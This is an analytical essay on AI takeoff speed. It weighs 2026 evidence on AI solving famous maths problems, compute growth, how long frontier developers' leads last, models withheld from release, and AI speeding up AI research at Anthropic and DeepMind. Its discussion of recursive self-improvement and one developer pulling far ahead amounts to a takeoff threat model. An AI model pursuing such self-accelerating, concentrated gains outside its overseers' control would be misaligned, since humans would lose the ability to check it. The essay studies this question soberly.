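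The record of open problems is harder to dismiss as evidence of a jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks unsolved problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. By Grace's method, this is more than 30 years of progress in half a year, making it the only recent candidate to clear her ten-year threshold.

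The count depends on more than ability, though. It leaves out partial progress, and it rises when companies try more problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to a model. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried. A model with a tenth of that success rate would have solved about two dozen. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. At such prices, a modest success rate can produce hundreds of theorems in a single day.

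More mathematicians had also started using AI. Some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began experimenting with them after several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Lists of open problems can also change without new discoveries. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some of the solutions were years old. Such late updates are unlikely to matter much for the most discussed problems, because mathematicians follow their status closely.

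The best comparison may be with the first transatlantic flight. AI was improving at mathematics faster than human mathematicians were, but this hardly affected the list of famous open problems while the best humans were still ahead. Once models could do what the best humans couldn't, years of improvement appeared in the record at once. GPT-6 Astra was on trend on the general ECI, which fits this explanation. But the index can't rule out a sudden gain at the very top, because a benchmark on which models already score 98% can barely show one.

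The number of solved problems jumped, though the underlying ability may have risen smoothly. Byrnes described this kind of threshold in his reply to Hanson, and it has now had a large effect in at least one field.

### Smooth progress can be fast

Hanson claimed that progress is not lumpy and concluded that human-level AI is not close. To support that conclusion, he also needs an estimate of how fast the small steps arrive.

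Smooth growth can happen at very different speeds. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, it doubles 20 times in a decade, which is a factor of about a million. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, gives one doubling every two years, or a factor of 32 in a decade, so 20 doublings would take 40 years.

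Suppose, for illustration, that the past rates behind Hanson's century estimate reflected computers improving at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, and that AI progress depends only on the number of compute doublings. A century would then contain 50 doublings. At two doublings a year, those would take 25 years, or until 2037 if counted from Hanson's 2012 projection.

His two-hundred-year example has the same weakness, because luck averages out only if the delays are mostly independent. Faster growth in compute or research spending speeds up most of the steps at once, so its effects don't average out. The arrival date could then move by many decades, even if no single step is large.

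The compute figures shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because fourfold annual growth cannot continue indefinitely, although Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that it plausibly could for another five years. Training compute may already be growing more slowly at some developers. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and after three years of fourfold growth a model would take more than ten times as many operations as most of the 2026 Claude models in Kaplan's account.

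Smooth progress can also accelerate without limit, at least on paper. Shah and colleagues describe a simple model in which AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. If A is the efficiency of the software, it grows according to

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each takes longer. Progress has no jumps in either case, but in the accelerating one it could look like a jump to anyone watching the calendar.

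The evidence on which case applies is inconclusive. In computer chess, where the data are best, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests progress would slow down. Their median estimates for other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which makes acceleration look easier than it is. It also ignores growth in the number of computers, which makes acceleration look harder.

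## How far one developer gets ahead of the others

AI can progress very quickly without any one company getting far ahead, as long as the others keep up. Hanson expected that they would. The most direct way to check this is to look at how long past leads have lasted.

### Leads in months

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 has had the longest lead of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), staying at the top for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model also loses first place when its own developer releases a better one, so a company can lead for longer than any of its models.

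By 23 October 2026, three companies were nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in joint first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them on 166. Astra had scored 166 a month earlier, so the leaders were probably only about a point ahead, which is less than four weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. In mid-November the testing company Artificial Analysis, which uses a different index, ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

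Reasoning training is a better test of Hanson's claim, because it was a large advance that one company had first. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. By February, R1 was almost level with OpenAI's o1 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The advance was worth perhaps a factor of ten on some tests, well short of Hanson's hundredfold example, and OpenAI had it to itself for about four months.

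Arena turns its votes into scores like chess ratings, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses those scores to track the gaps between developers. The last column below uses the standard chess formula to convert each gap into the share of votes the stronger model should win.

| Gap on Arena | Date | Points | Votes for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google | early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
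| First over fourth developer | a year before the 2026 report | about 97 | 64% |
| First over fourth developer | March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 73% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 51% |
| Best closed over best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 57% |
| Best US over best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 51% |
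| Best US over best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 56% |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly caught up with closed models in 2024 and then fell back somewhat. Chinese models also fell back somewhat after February 2025. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Rich developers can fall behind too. Meta's Arena scores have hardly risen since early 2025, and in March 2026 its best model was 168 points behind the leader.

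Arena probably makes the leaders look closer than they are. Voters mostly can't judge whether a model would be good at AI research, and Stanford HAI cites evidence that developers can raise their scores by adapting to the site. But the ECI, which uses benchmarks instead of votes, also shows the leaders close together. Apart from GPT-4's year-long lead, the public record fits Hanson's claim well.

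### The same discovery twice

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the same mathematical result at almost the same time. OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Most experts had believed the hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together. Anthropic posted a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said its model had found the core algorithm on 16 October.

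Four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs establish that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing its determinant, which has a similar formula. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

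If either company had been years ahead in mathematics, the other would probably not have matched it twice in a month. But the release dates don't show the exact gap. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does, and Anthropic had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release. Both companies were also trying to solve famous problems, and people remember a coincidence better than a result that only one company found. The two cases suggest leads of weeks or perhaps months, in a field where computers can check the answers.

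### The old debate, scored

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether rivals could share improvements. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought AI designs were so different that a change to one would rarely help another. He therefore expected an AI that improved itself to keep the gains. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a confusing variety of styles and then settle on one, which makes improvements easier to share.

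The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored predictions from the 2008–2013 debate by asking whose followers would have been less surprised by the years since. It credits Hanson on how widely advances would be shared, since nearly everyone now uses neural networks, mostly Transformers, and a better Transformer helps with speech, images and text. It also credits him on compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but most of the progress after 2012 depended on vastly larger machines.

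Yudkowsky won the argument over Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had considered a promising route to AI. Modern systems don't use it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before emulations (scanned human brains running on computers), while Hanson leaned slightly the other way. The post counts this as a small point for Yudkowsky because both men were very unsure about dates. Overall, the post puts Hanson slightly ahead, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

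The main objection is that many of the predictions were too vague to score. The post's author found it painful to extract clear ones from 700 pages, and one reader said that predictions people still dispute after the event are like astrology. Yudkowsky has also argued that general models such as GPT-3 support him, because Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many specialised areas. The author searched the debate and found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise so widely. Even so, GPT-3 fits badly with Hanson's view of intelligence as a large collection of tools with limited uses.

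The points about sharing matter most for a sudden takeoff, and they seem right for the period the post covers. The point about compute needs more caution now, since Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of Anthropic's recent progress. Sharing also depended heavily on researchers publishing their methods, and companies can stop publishing theirs.

### A small group in front

A few companies could get far ahead of everyone else while staying close to each other. Epoch AI (2026) noted in January that AI companies' combined revenue had reached tens of billions of dollars a year, and that single data centres cost similar amounts. Few organisations can afford that, and the companies that succeed earn more money to spend on compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and tenfold a year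 at Anthropic.

Some methods give larger gains with more compute, as the Transformer did. These methods add to the advantage of the largest developers, because a smaller company with less compute can copy them and still benefit less.

The public rankings may also understate the leaders' advantage, because the strongest models are no longer public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees doubt that these models can be released safely, and some are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Competitors can't study a withheld model's answers or train their own models on them.

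This is good evidence that the gap between the leaders and everyone else is larger than it looks. It is much weaker evidence about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because both are holding models back. Hanson's claim is about a single project, so having two or three companies at the front doesn't refute it. But it does make his picture of growth spread across the whole world less convincing.

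### AI that does AI research

A foom also requires a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the work of building better AI. Such a loop could turn a small lead into a large one.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of AI's role in its own research, as part of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

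By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. An obvious weakness of these figures is that Claude rated its own role.

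Even an accurate share isn't enough to calculate how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller if people spend the saved time checking Claude's work or waiting for experiments to finish.

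METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the study, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

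The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which shows progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. But it had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

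Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the public evidence favors Hanson. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, in which case part of the 1.9 is catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined figure could be misleading.

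Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace stepped up once, at Claude Mythos, and did not otherwise change. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

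In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

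The October report is the better evidence because it rests on an internal index that had risen at a steady rate, though this may have changed by late November. It also shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. In the same month that Google reported no speed-up, its best public model was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. If Anthropic's research had been running at double speed for months, this had not yet caused Google's public models to fall far behind.

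### Whether the loop would stay in one company

A developer's lead depends largely on how far extra research effort can go without extra compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and only improvement in the methods sped up. She reasons that methods must therefore improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed.

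Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of improvement = √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up good ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the required increase in labour to about tenfold. Anthropic staff gave answers as high as twelvefold in informal polls, but METR put little weight on those answers.

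Cotra finds this alarming because an effect that large could compound very quickly. But under the same formula, a hundredfold increase in labour makes methods improve only ten times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR nevertheless saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

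A shortage of compute would slow the leader, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone catch up. Rivals can copy a method much more easily than a fleet of data centres, but only if they learn about it. Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that the company thinks it knows things its rivals don't. Such a secret can last as little as a few months, as it did with reasoning training, at least when competitors can see what the finished model does. A method that improves only internal models would be harder to notice.

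The best reason to doubt that one feedback loop would stay local is that rival companies can run their own. But a rival that stays exactly three months behind could still fall further behind in ability if progress speeds up. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a three-month lead makes the leader's methods 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, times as efficient as the rival's. At double that pace, roughly what METR estimates for Anthropic's overall progress, the ratio is about 1.7. If efficiency tripled every month, it would be 27.
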